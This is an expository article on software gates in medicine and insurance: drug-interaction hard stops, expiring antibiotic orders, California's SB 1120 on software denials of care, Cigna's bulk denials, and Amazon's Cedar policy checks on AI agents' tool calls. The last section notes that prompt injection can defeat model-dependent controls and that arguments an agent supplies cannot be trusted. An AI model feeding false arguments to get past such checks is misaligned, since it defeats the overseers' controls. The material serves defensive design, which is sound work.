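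These routes differ in who makes the decision. The block is still hard if the clinician has to persuade a pharmacist, but it is soft if the clinician can type a reason and continue, since the software cannot check whether the reason is true.

The wording also treated the two drugs differently. It included an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but clinicians ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic were told only to stop the antibiotic. Some patients need both drugs, and the text gave their doctors no obvious way to order the warfarin.

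### Four delayed treatments

The researchers searched monthly for patients whose treatment the block had disrupted and found four in total. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, should have received it to prevent infection, but nobody prescribed it. The other two received warfarin one day and three days late. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

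The second patient went without the drug even though the software had an exception route. If the infection was *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, as seems likely, typing the reason into the alert window would have released the order.

The false blocks affected 4 of the 52 patients whose orders triggered an alert, or about one in 13, which is a high rate for a rule that nearly everyone considered sound. The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because its members were so sure the block would work that they thought it might be unethical to leave the control group without it. They approved the trial on condition of monthly monitoring, which revealed the delays.

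The trial did not establish whether the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar note that finding out how many of the patients who received both drugs bled would require a review of their records. Without that number, nobody can compare the four delays with the bleeding the block may have prevented. The board stopped the trial because of the risk from the delays, and the hospitals went back to phone calls. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year continued to receive both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

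### Antibiotic orders that expire

An Australian health district used the word "hardstop" for a different feature, which ends an antibiotic order after a preset time, five days by default, unless the prescriber acts. It is meant to make doctors reconsider treatments that would otherwise continue, since unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria. Prescribers can switch the stop off when they write the order or at any time afterwards, so it isn't a hard block for prescribers who notice it.

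Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues (2022), in *Antibiotic “hardstop” on electronic prescribing*, studied patients at the district's two hospitals who had pneumonia or an infected flare-up of chronic lung disease. They compared 100 records from 2017, before the stop, with 100 from 2019. The average length of treatment fell by about two days. Days of therapy, a measure that counts each antibiotic separately, fell by about three.

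It is hard to say how much of this was due to the stop, because the district introduced it together with electronic prescribing and the study had no group with the new software but without the stop. The 2017 sample also contained twice as many patients who had needed intensive care, although scores for the severity of infection were similar. The reductions were not statistically significant for either illness on its own, perhaps because the groups were small.

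The software ended at least one order for 34 of the 100 patients in the 2019 group. Doctors had intended to end treatment for 12 of them. They switched another 10 from a drip to tablets and continued the antibiotic for 10 more. The remaining two had unintended gaps in treatment of 24 and 48 hours, with no recorded harm. Galimam and colleagues mention two contributing factors: a stop that fell on a weekend, when fewer staff were working, and a system outage that forced staff back to paper charts.

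In Philadelphia, the clinician was at the screen when the block appeared and knew at once that the order had failed. When an antibiotic order expires, there may be nobody at the screen, so a false block can go unnoticed until someone realises a dose is missing. Failing closed does not protect the patient in this case, because the missed dose is what causes harm.

Other hospitals have had the same problem. In *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders*, Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues (2020) studied treatment interruptions that occurred because nobody renewed an order. A targeted intervention cut the share of low-strength trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole doses that patients presumably missed from 8.4 to 6.2 percent. Such gaps don't necessarily show up in hospital-wide outcomes. In *Safety of Automatic End Dates for Antimicrobial Orders to Facilitate Stewardship*,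 Ross and Beus (2016) found no difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions after a large children's hospital introduced automatic end dates.

The benefits vary too. Dash, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy* that an automatic stop at 72 hours reduced the share of antimicrobial courses lasting longer than 72 hours from 44 to 38 percent at a Toronto children's hospital.

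Some hospitals use a precondition that blocks an antibiotic order until the prescriber enters a duration. Wright, Gillon and colleagues (2025) found in *Requiring durations of therapy at the time of antibiotic order entry* that this reduced antibiotic use from 154 to 119 days of therapy per 1,000 patient days in children treated before doctors had confirmed the cause of infection. But Meara (2021) reported in *Mandatory Stop Dates, Indication Documentation Do Not Impact Length of Antibiotic Therapy* that the length of treatment did not change at a community hospital that required both a duration and a reason for the prescription.

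*Antimicrobial Stewardship Strategy*, from the Canadian agency Public Health Ontario, says that prescribers should have enough notice to reassess the patient before an antibiotic is stopped, and that no antibiotic should end without the prescriber's knowledge. A reminder the day before would meet this standard only if it reached someone on duty.

### How typical these results are

In 2018 Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in medical software. Bresnick reports in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* that most of the studies found improvements in care. Four compared hard stops with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. But no study compared how often the two kinds harmed patients. The Philadelphia trial did not make this comparison either, because its control group had phone calls instead of a soft block in the software.

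The review also describes how staff got round hard stops. Doctors at one hospital had to document the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note, and some avoided the template that contained the block, so the check never ran on their notes. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered a stop. False entries are especially harmful in a medical record because other doctors may later rely on them.

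*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, including the Philadelphia trial. Prescribing improved in 58 (84 percent). Only 11 reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. One found more infections after heart surgery when an alert shortened the use of preventive antibiotics, though its researchers considered the increase acceptable.

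The evidence is weaker than the 84 percent suggests. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 studies without random assignment but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the 56 did not account for seasonal changes in illness, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. Bell and colleagues also sorted alerts by whether they interrupted the prescriber, not by whether the prescriber could override them, so their totals do not isolate the effect of a hard block. The change in prescribing in Philadelphia was typical, but researchers there also looked for patients harmed by the block, which was unusual. Other hospitals may have had similar delays that nobody looked for.

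### When an exception route helps

The case for exceptions is that no short rule can anticipate every patient. The case against is that people will use the exception when they shouldn't. Both can be put into one inequality. Let q be the share of blocked orders that patients need, h the harm of withholding one of these orders, and b the harm of carrying out an order that should have stayed blocked. Suppose the exception route releases a share e of the needed orders and a share f of the others. The route reduces total harm if

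q × e × h > (1 − q) × f × b

If one blocked order in ten is needed, and withholding a needed drug does as much harm as giving one that should have stayed blocked, an exception route helps only if needed orders are more than nine times as likely as the others to get through. If withholding a needed drug is nine times as harmful, the route helps as long as needed orders are at all more likely to get through. The argument for an exception is therefore strongest where refusal is dangerous and weakest where few blocked orders are needed and people override out of habit.

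Bell and colleagues cite a finding that clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic. Citigroup's trader similarly dismissed hundreds of soft warnings at once. If clinicians can override a stop with one click, they will probably release most of the wrong orders along with the right ones.

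Making overrides difficult does not by itself reliably separate necessary orders from unnecessary ones, though. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an earlier study in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned after only 3 percent of alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time. The override rate does not show whether the other 97 percent of repeat tests were unnecessary or whether some doctors gave up on tests they needed because they had no time to call.

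### Who approves, what to record and how soon

The person who approves an exception should be someone other than the person who requests it, and should know enough to refuse. A pharmacist meets both requirements for a drug interaction. The prescriber then can't override the block without the pharmacist, but the pharmacist can start approving requests out of habit if most of them are legitimate. Designers can reduce the number of requests by writing common exceptions into the rule. For example, the Philadelphia software could have checked the patient's record for a condition that calls for pneumonia prevention, and allowed the order based on that trusted fact instead of a typed reason or a phone call.

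Hospitals have also had to control exceptions at the drug cabinet. Automated cabinets on wards let nurses take some medicines before a pharmacist has checked the prescription, which is called an override. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in cases that were not urgent. Causes include queues and confusion about when an override is allowed. One proposal is to tie override access to the reason for the medicine, which would also help administrators see why nurses use overrides.

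For each exception, the hospital needs to record who asked for it, who approved it, the reason, the evidence for that reason, and the times of the request and the answer. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* found that alerts and automatic cancellation both reduced unnecessary blood tests. However, the study did not collect detailed reasons for overrides or information about the effects on patients, which the paper says could help refine the alerts.

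A log of exceptions also misses the most serious false blocks, in which the clinician gives up after a refusal and never asks for an exception. To find them, someone has to follow up a sample of abandoned orders and check whether those patients needed the drug. The Philadelphia researchers' monthly review was a check of this kind.

The answer must also arrive before the delay does harm. Winters, Thiemann and Brotman (2010), in *Impact of a Restrictive Antimicrobial Policy on the Process and Timing*, measured the cost of waiting for approval at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Doctors there needed approval for certain antibiotics between 8 am and 10 pm. At night they could give a first dose without it. The researchers examined 3,251 urgent first orders and counted those that patients received more than an hour late:

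| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics that needed approval by day | 46.1% | 38.8% |
| Antibiotics that never needed approval | 36.4% | 36.6% |

A heavier daytime workload does not easily explain the difference, because the unrestricted drugs were no later by day than at night. Subtracting the day-night change for unrestricted drugs from the change for restricted drugs suggests that approval made about 7.5 percent of urgent orders more than an hour late. Winters and colleagues had no data on whether this harmed patients, but doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, aim to give antibiotics within an hour. Many doses of unrestricted drugs were also late, so approval was only part of the problem.

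They suggested releasing the first dose of an urgent antibiotic without approval and requiring approval for later doses. A veterans' hospital in San Francisco has a similar arrangement. UCSF's *Restricted Antimicrobials at San Francisco VA (VASF)* names a pharmacist to contact during the day and an infectious disease doctor in the evening. For orders outside those hours, the pharmacy releases a single dose and specialists later decide whether to continue treatment.

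This limits the harm from a mistake in either direction, because one dose is a small part of most treatments. It might have suited the Philadelphia patient who waited three days for the antibiotic, since the interaction with warfarin usually takes days to develop. But someone must review the order before the second dose is due, or the treatment lapses unnoticed, as it did for the two Australian patients.

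## Laws that bar software from denying medical care

A health insurer's approval process is a gate, because the insurer will not pay for certain treatments until it agrees that the patient needs them. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds a second gate, on the insurer's refusals. Software can help review a request, but only a qualified clinician may deny it on medical grounds.

### What SB 1120 requires

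*California SB 1120* (2024), whose text is in AGORA, applies when health plans, insurers and their contractors decide whether care is medically necessary, which roughly means clinically appropriate for that patient. It covers reviews before, during and after treatment. Under a rule that predates SB 1120, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120 added that an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care even partly on those grounds. The clinician must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

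The statute does not list approval among the forbidden actions, and it lets ordinary "health plan personnel" approve requests, so software can probably approve them too. However, one sentence in the statute reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, and an approval is arguably such a determination. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats that sentence without resolving the question. The encoding below assumes that software may approve requests.

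Software may gather records, compare a request with clinical criteria and make a recommendation. It must use the patient's own clinical information and can't base its result solely on group data. Regulators may inspect the software.

The insurer must decide on care that has not yet finished within five business days, or within 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger. A denial sent to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision.

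### Other states and Medicare

At least ten states had passed laws limiting AI in health insurance decisions by December 2026. InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and Blue States Alike Want to Limit AI in Insurance* lists 2024 laws in California and Illinois and 2025 laws in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* adds 2026 laws in Washington, Utah and Indiana, and the National Law Review describes a law in Iowa. Minnesota's legislature passed a similar bill in May 2026.

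The wording of these laws varies, as five of them show:

| State | Passed | Rule for denials on medical necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2025 | The medical director reviews each one and uses independent judgment |
| Nebraska | 2025 | An algorithm cannot be the sole basis |
| Iowa | 2026 | Software may do the first review but cannot be the sole basis |
| Washington | 2026 | Only licensed professionals may deny, and AI cannot be the sole basis |
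| Utah | 2026 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment (from January 2027) |

A "sole basis" rule is easier to satisfy than California's, because a reviewer who follows the software's recommendation and adds one reason of their own has arguably complied. Arizona's rule is stricter about the reviewer and applies regardless of the technology used. The American Medical Association notes that earlier drafts of the law focused on AI, while the final version bars medical directors from relying solely on recommendations from any source.

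President Trump wants to limit state regulation of AI, and a federal order required the Commerce Department to evaluate state AI laws by March 2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that the department had not published its evaluation by mid-2026.

Some patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, get their coverage through private Medicare Advantage plans. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 422.566, requires a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a plan's denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes federal guidance on insurers' use of AI as relatively sparse, though CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has set out limits for these plans.

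Traditional Medicare rarely required advance approval until 1 January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers more than a dozen procedures. AAMC's *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare* explains that doctors can request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed after treatment but before payment. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, reports that technology companies carry out the reviews and may use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial.

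The companies have a financial reason to refuse requests. Hanson quotes a government finding that their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), nobody can appeal until the doctor has performed the service and billed for it. If the doctor will not treat the patient without assurance of being paid, there is nothing to appeal, and the company keeps its payment.

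Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials it questioned. The letters became public through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. The group campaigns for legal limits on such systems, but CMS's letters support its complaint about delays. A House committee voted in September 2025 to block spending on WISeR, but Congress left that provision out of the final law, and the pilot was still running in November 2026.

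### The rule as a state machine

SB 1120's central rule fits into a small state machine, a program that keeps each request in one of a few states and permits only certain moves between them:

```
received:
    software finds the criteria met     → approved by software
    any other result, or a crash        → waiting for a clinician

waiting for a clinician:
    a qualified clinician approves,
    modifies or denies the request      → decided by a clinician

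approved by software:      no further moves
decided by a clinician:    no further moves
```

No transition leads from the software's output to a denial. The software's least favourable output sends the request to a person, and so does a crash.

The gate has to use trusted facts to check that the clinician is qualified. It can confirm the clinician's identity from a login and their licence from the state's register. Competence is harder to check, because someone must first write a table of which specialties can judge which treatments. The decision must also identify the request it concerns.

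The property to test is that every denial follows a recorded decision to deny, made on that case by a qualified clinician. For a request r denied at time t:

denied(r, t) ⟹ there are a clinician c and a time s < t such that decided(c, r, deny, s) and qualified(c, r, s)

This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, since a signature added later can't repair a denial that has already gone out.

A tester can check the machine completely by listing its transitions. There are seven events: the software finds the criteria met, finds them not met, or crashes; a qualified clinician approves, modifies or denies; and the deadline passes. With four states, that makes 28 combinations. Six should move the request to another state, and the other 22 should leave it where it is. Only one, a clinician denying a waiting request, should produce a denial. The tester then repeats the clinician's events with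 an expired licence, with the wrong specialty, and with a signature for another request. None of these should change the request's state.

The list covers only denials that pass through the machine. To find the others, the tester replays real logs, starting from the letters and unpaid bills that patients received and working back to the decisions:

| Request | Logged events | Letter to patient | Test |
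|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Criteria met | Approval | Pass |
| 102 | Criteria not met; clinician denies | Denial | Pass |
| 103 | Criteria not met | Denial | Fail |
| 104 | Criteria not met; deadline passes | None | Pass |

Another program, such as an old billing system, may have sent the letter for request 103. The machine's own log would still show that request as waiting, so a tester who started from that log would miss the violation.

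### Lapsed requests, partial approvals and relabelled denials

Request 104 passes the gate because nobody denied it, but a patient who cannot pay without insurance is no better off than after a refusal. SB 1120 bars software from delaying care, but a gate cannot make a clinician review the request. Instead, the law requires an insurer that will miss a deadline to tell the doctor and patient in writing what it is waiting for and when it expects to decide, and the regulator can fine the insurer for each failure. Under this section, a late request is not automatically approved.

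An insurer could choose to have its software approve any request still waiting at the deadline. It would then pay for some unnecessary treatment whenever it had too few reviewers, which would give it a reason to hire more. At a minimum, the software must never deny a request because the deadline has passed. A clean-up program that closes old requests as "withdrawn" would have that effect.

Software can also cause delay before the five-day period starts. The period begins only once the insurer has the information it reasonably needs and has requested, so a program that automatically asks for another document postpones the deadline. A test of the logs should therefore measure the total time from when the doctor first submitted the request.

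A gate that blocks only denials misses partial approvals. Suppose a doctor requests 12 sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves six. The software records an approval, but under the statute this is a modification, which only a clinician may make. The gate should accept the software's approval only if the treatment, amount and duration match the request, and tests should cover modifications as well as denials. Even then, a program could approve six sessions and open a new request for the other six, so the tester has to compare the total approved with the doctor's original request.

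The law applies only when medical necessity plays some part in a refusal, so software may still reject a claim because the patient has no policy or a billing code is missing. But an insurer could write its judgments about medical necessity into a list of accepted codes and then call every mismatch a clerical error. Testers should sample these administrative refusals too, and check whether the underlying rule is about which patients need the treatment.

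### Cigna's bulk denials

The hardest case for these laws is a clinician who signs everything. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that this was happening at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's system, PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compared the procedure on a bill with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it. If they did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000.

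Doctors would spend 100 hours on 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, but 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

ProPublica's main example is Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. An insurer that measures its errors by counting successful appeals will therefore miss most of its wrongful denials.

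Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna says that the review covers about 50 tests and procedures and denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment. The company says that 94 percent of the claims are paid automatically, that medical directors review the rest, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says that the software only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI.

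The timing matters because the patient has already had the test and the harm is a bill. But the 94 percent figure does not show whether anyone examined the claims that Cigna refused. SB 1120 might still cover PxDx despite the other two points, because it applies to reviews after treatment and to any "software tool".

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its plans and state law required. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected that argument. The judge found that a plan promising a decision by a medical director does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also applied California's older rule on who may deny care, reasoning that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on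 a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so the order does not establish that Cigna broke the law. The judge also dismissed all claims for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients. Lawyers for both sides were still gathering evidence when they signed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August. The trial was then scheduled for November 2027.

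All 121,000 of that doctor's denials could pass the state machine, since each had a doctor's signature. A stricter machine would require a separate signature for each request and keep the "deny" button disabled until the clinician had opened the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The process ProPublica described could not meet that precondition. But a clinician could still satisfy the stricter machine by opening each file, glancing at it and signing.

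### The SCHUFA judgment

Human sign-off also matters under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. Because lenders make the final decision on a loan, it was unclear whether a score could itself count as a decision.

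In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the CJEU relied on the German court's account that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the CJEU read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

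The ruling did not ban credit scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reports that the case went back to the German court, which had to decide whether the score had been decisive for this applicant and whether one of the law's exceptions applied.

Applied to the state machine, the same reasoning would move the decision to an earlier point. If clinicians deny almost every request that the software sends them, the software in effect decides when it fails to approve a request, and the signature is a formality. The log contains the figure needed to check this:

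denial rate = requests denied by clinicians ÷ requests sent to clinicians

If clinicians agreed with the software 99.9 percent of the time, that would be a reason to investigate, but it would not settle whether they were thinking about the cases, because attentive reviewers working with accurate software could agree with it just as often. California's statute requires the clinician to consider the individual case however often the software is right, so it does not rely on the agreement rate.

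### What code can establish about a clinician's decision

Code can establish that someone logged in as a particular clinician, that the clinician held a valid licence, and that the decision concerned this request and came before the denial. It can also record which documents the clinician opened and for how long. These records are enough to rule out an unsigned denial, and a signature after 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the file. A longer time is weaker evidence that someone did read it, because if an insurer sets a minimum of two minutes, a clinician can leave the file open that long without reading it.

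Nor can a log directly show whether the clinician would have noticed a mistake. Let w be the share of requests that the software wrongly sends for denial, and c the share of those mistakes that the clinician catches. If the clinician never wrongly approves a request, then:

share approved by the clinician = w × c

A result near zero could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that the clinician rarely catches its mistakes. An insurer can find out which by planting fictitious requests that a careful reader would approve. A clinician who catches half of such errors has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing 20 in a row, so denying all 20 would be good evidence of rubber-stamping. The insurer can also have a second clinician review a sample of real denials without seeing the software's recommendation or the first decision.

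These tests measure how carefully a clinician works in general, so they cannot show that the clinician considered a particular patient's circumstances, as SB 1120 requires for each denial.

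## Cedar and Amazon's policy check on agents' tool calls

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a gate for AI agents, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, that works much like the one in the refund example. It checks tool calls against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for stating who may do what. AWS announced a preview on 2 December 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) and the full release on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

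The check runs outside the agent's code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two reasons for this. Prompt injection can defeat controls that depend on the model, and checks written into each tool are hard to audit because they are spread across many programs.

### One refund request, from model to log

AgentCore intercepts tool calls at the gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. An administrator attaches a policy engine to the gateway, and the engine decides whether to allow each call.

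AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* includes a sample refund. The model asks for the refund tool with three arguments: order number 12345, an amount of 450 dollars and the reason "Defective product". The agent's program sends this to the gateway in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It also sends a login token, a signed statement of who the user is. The gateway turns all this into a Cedar request with four parts:

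| Part | In this request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The logged-in user | Login token |
| Action | Paying a refund | Model's tool call |
| Resource | The gateway | AWS configuration |
| Context | Order 12345, 450 dollars, the reason | Model's tool call |

The policy engine checks these four parts against its rules and returns allow or deny. If it allows the call, the gateway runs the refund tool and sends the result to the agent. Otherwise the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives an error with an explanation such as "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service logs every decision in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring system.

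The principal is whoever the token identifies. If the agent logs in under its own account for every conversation, the gateway receives the same principal for every customer, so no rule can restrict each customer to the orders they may claim on. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists this as a common mistake.

### How Cedar decides

In Cedar, the shop's refund rule could look like this:

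```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
    context.input.orderOwner == principal.id &&
    context.input.orderAgeDays < 30 &&
    context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The first word is the rule's effect, either permit or forbid. The lines in round brackets set its scope, here any logged-in user who calls the refund tool through the shop's gateway. The "when" clause that follows sets conditions, and a rule may also have an "unless" clause, which lists exceptions. A request satisfies a rule if it falls within the scope, every "when" condition is true, and every "unless" condition is false.

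Cedar's documentation gives the procedure for combining the rules:

1. If the request satisfies any forbid rule, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if it satisfies any permit rule, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

With P for the set of permit rules and F for the set of forbid rules, a request r gets through under exactly this condition:

allow(r) ⟺ (some p in P is satisfied by r) and (no f in F is satisfied by r)

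Changing the order of Cedar's rules cannot change a decision. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so an administrator who moves a line can accidentally allow traffic that was previously blocked. With Cedar, a security team can also write a forbid rule once and know that no current or future permit rule will override it.

The refund rule needs the order's owner and age, but an AgentCore rule cannot query the shop's records, where these are stored. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules can use only the tool's arguments and the claims in the login token. Newer AWS documentation adds the current time. An interceptor, which is custom code that the gateway runs before or after a tool call, can supply the missing facts. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes interceptors as a companion to Cedar rules.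 The shop's interceptor could look up order 12345 and add its owner and age to the request.

It must overwrite anything the model has put in those fields, or the facts are no longer trusted. AWS's article on choosing Cedar gets this wrong in one example. The article explains that arguments come from the model, but its example rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date and takes that date from the arguments. The rule would accept any false date within the last 90 days, even though the article argues that Cedar rejects unexpected arguments.

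Rules that rely on login claims can also authorize the wrong person. The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* checks that the username is "John" before allowing a user to pay refunds. If John leaves and the company gives his username to a new employee, that employee gets his right to pay refunds. Cedar's security guide recommends identifiers that nobody can change or reuse.

### When an attribute is missing

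Suppose order C09 has no date on record, so the interceptor leaves its age out of the request. Cedar cannot compare a missing value with 30, so evaluating the rule produces an error. Cedar then decides as if the rule did not exist.

That is safe for the permit rule above, since no other rule allows the refund, but unsafe if the shop splits its policy into a permit rule for amounts up to 500 dollars and a forbid rule for old orders. The table gives the decision on a 120-dollar refund when the order's age is missing. In the last three rows, the shop also has the permit rule for amounts.

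| Rule about age | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| permit when age < 30 | Error, rule skipped | deny |
| forbid when age >= 30 | Error, rule skipped | allow |
| forbid when age is present and age >= 30 | Not satisfied | allow |
| forbid unless age is present and age < 30 | Satisfied | deny |

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a similar case about network access. A permit rule let everyone connect, and a forbid rule blocked access to the administrators' server unless the request was marked as coming from the administrators' network. The application left the mark out of other requests instead of setting it to false, so the forbid rule failed on the requests it was meant to stop, and Cedar allowed them.

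Cedar's designers knew about this risk and considered denying every request on which any rule produced an error. They worried that an application running well on 100 rules might refuse everything because of a mistake in the 101st. That concern is reasonable for a hospital's record system, but less so for a refund tool. Cedar reports each error alongside its decision, so an application can turn an allow into a deny when the list of errors isn't empty. The application's developer has to write that check, because the engine can only skip rules that produce errors. According to a comment in the source code, the team had debated other modes.

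The main safeguard is the validator, which checks rules against a schema before anyone uses them. A schema lists the attributes a request may contain, their types and whether each is required. AgentCore generates the schema from the tools' definitions. If the refund tool's definition marks the age as optional, the validator rejects a rule that uses the age without first checking that it is present.

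A hurried programmer may respond by adding "age is present and" to the forbid rule. The rule then passes validation because it can no longer produce an error, but the third row of the table shows that the shop still pays the refund when the age is missing. The edit also removes the error from Cedar's report, which was the only sign of the problem. The safe version forbids the refund unless the age is present and under 30.

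If the definition marks the age as required, the validator accepts the rule without a presence check. The validator's guarantee then covers only requests that fit the schema, so the system must also check each request against the schema. A tester can verify that it does by sending a call with no age and seeing whether the shop pays.

Errors can also go unnoticed until an emergency. One Cloud Please describes a rule that allows logins from the main site, or from an emergency account at any site. The rule contained a misspelling of the emergency attribute. Cedar stops evaluating an "or" as soon as one side is true, so every normal login worked without an error. The rule would have failed only when the main site was down and someone needed the emergency account. A validator with a schema catches the misspelling at once.

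### Undefined values in Rego

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, handles a missing value differently. A comparison with a missing field is undefined, which is neither true nor false, and the rule that contains it may produce no value. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* shows a query whose result is "undefined decision". The interception point then has no decision to act on, and what it does next depends on how its programmer handled that case.

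Styra, the company behind the Open Policy Agent, recommends a line that gives the decision a value when no rule does: `default allow := false`. With this line, a permission that depends on a missing field becomes a refusal. It does not help with a prohibition:

```
default allow := false

too_old if input.order_age_days >= 30

allow if {
    input.amount <= 500
    not too_old
}
```

When the age is missing, `too_old` is undefined and Rego treats `not too_old` as true, so the refund goes through and the default never applies. Both languages therefore allow the refund if the shop states its age limit as a prohibition and the age is missing. Cedar also returns an error that someone could notice, while Rego treats the undefined value as a normal part of evaluation.

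### Testing the engine

Even a correct rule needs a program that evaluates it correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS's developers tested their program by writing it twice. One version is a 1,673-line model in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The other is the production code, which has 15,693 lines of Rust and adds optimisations, helpful error messages and a parser.

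The developers proved seven properties of the model. Four concern the decision procedure: forbid overrides permit, the default is deny, every allowed request satisfies some permit rule, and rule order and duplicates don't affect the outcome. They also proved that the engine can ignore rules irrelevant to a request without changing its decision, that a rule accepted by the validator never causes a type error, and that every computation finishes. Most of the proof text concerns the validator. While writing the proofs, they found four bugs in it, including one that could have made it run forever.

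These proofs apply to the Lean model, but applications run the Rust code. To check that the two agree, the developers use differential random testing. A program generates random rules, data and requests, feeds them to both versions and compares the results. If the versions disagree, at least one is wrong. The developers run each test for six hours a day, and most tests try millions of inputs in that time.

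Random testing found 21 bugs, ten by comparing the Rust code with the model and the rest by testing the Rust code directly. In one of the ten, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing octal numbers and the model did not. Some programs read "010" as ten and others as eight, so a rule written to admit one address might admit another.

The developers generate a schema first, then data, rules and requests that fit it, because most completely random inputs would mention attributes that don't exist and test only the error handling. Even so, in a typical run 35.5 percent of the generated conditions were just the word "true" or "false". The developers added another generator that reduced this to 9.7 percent.

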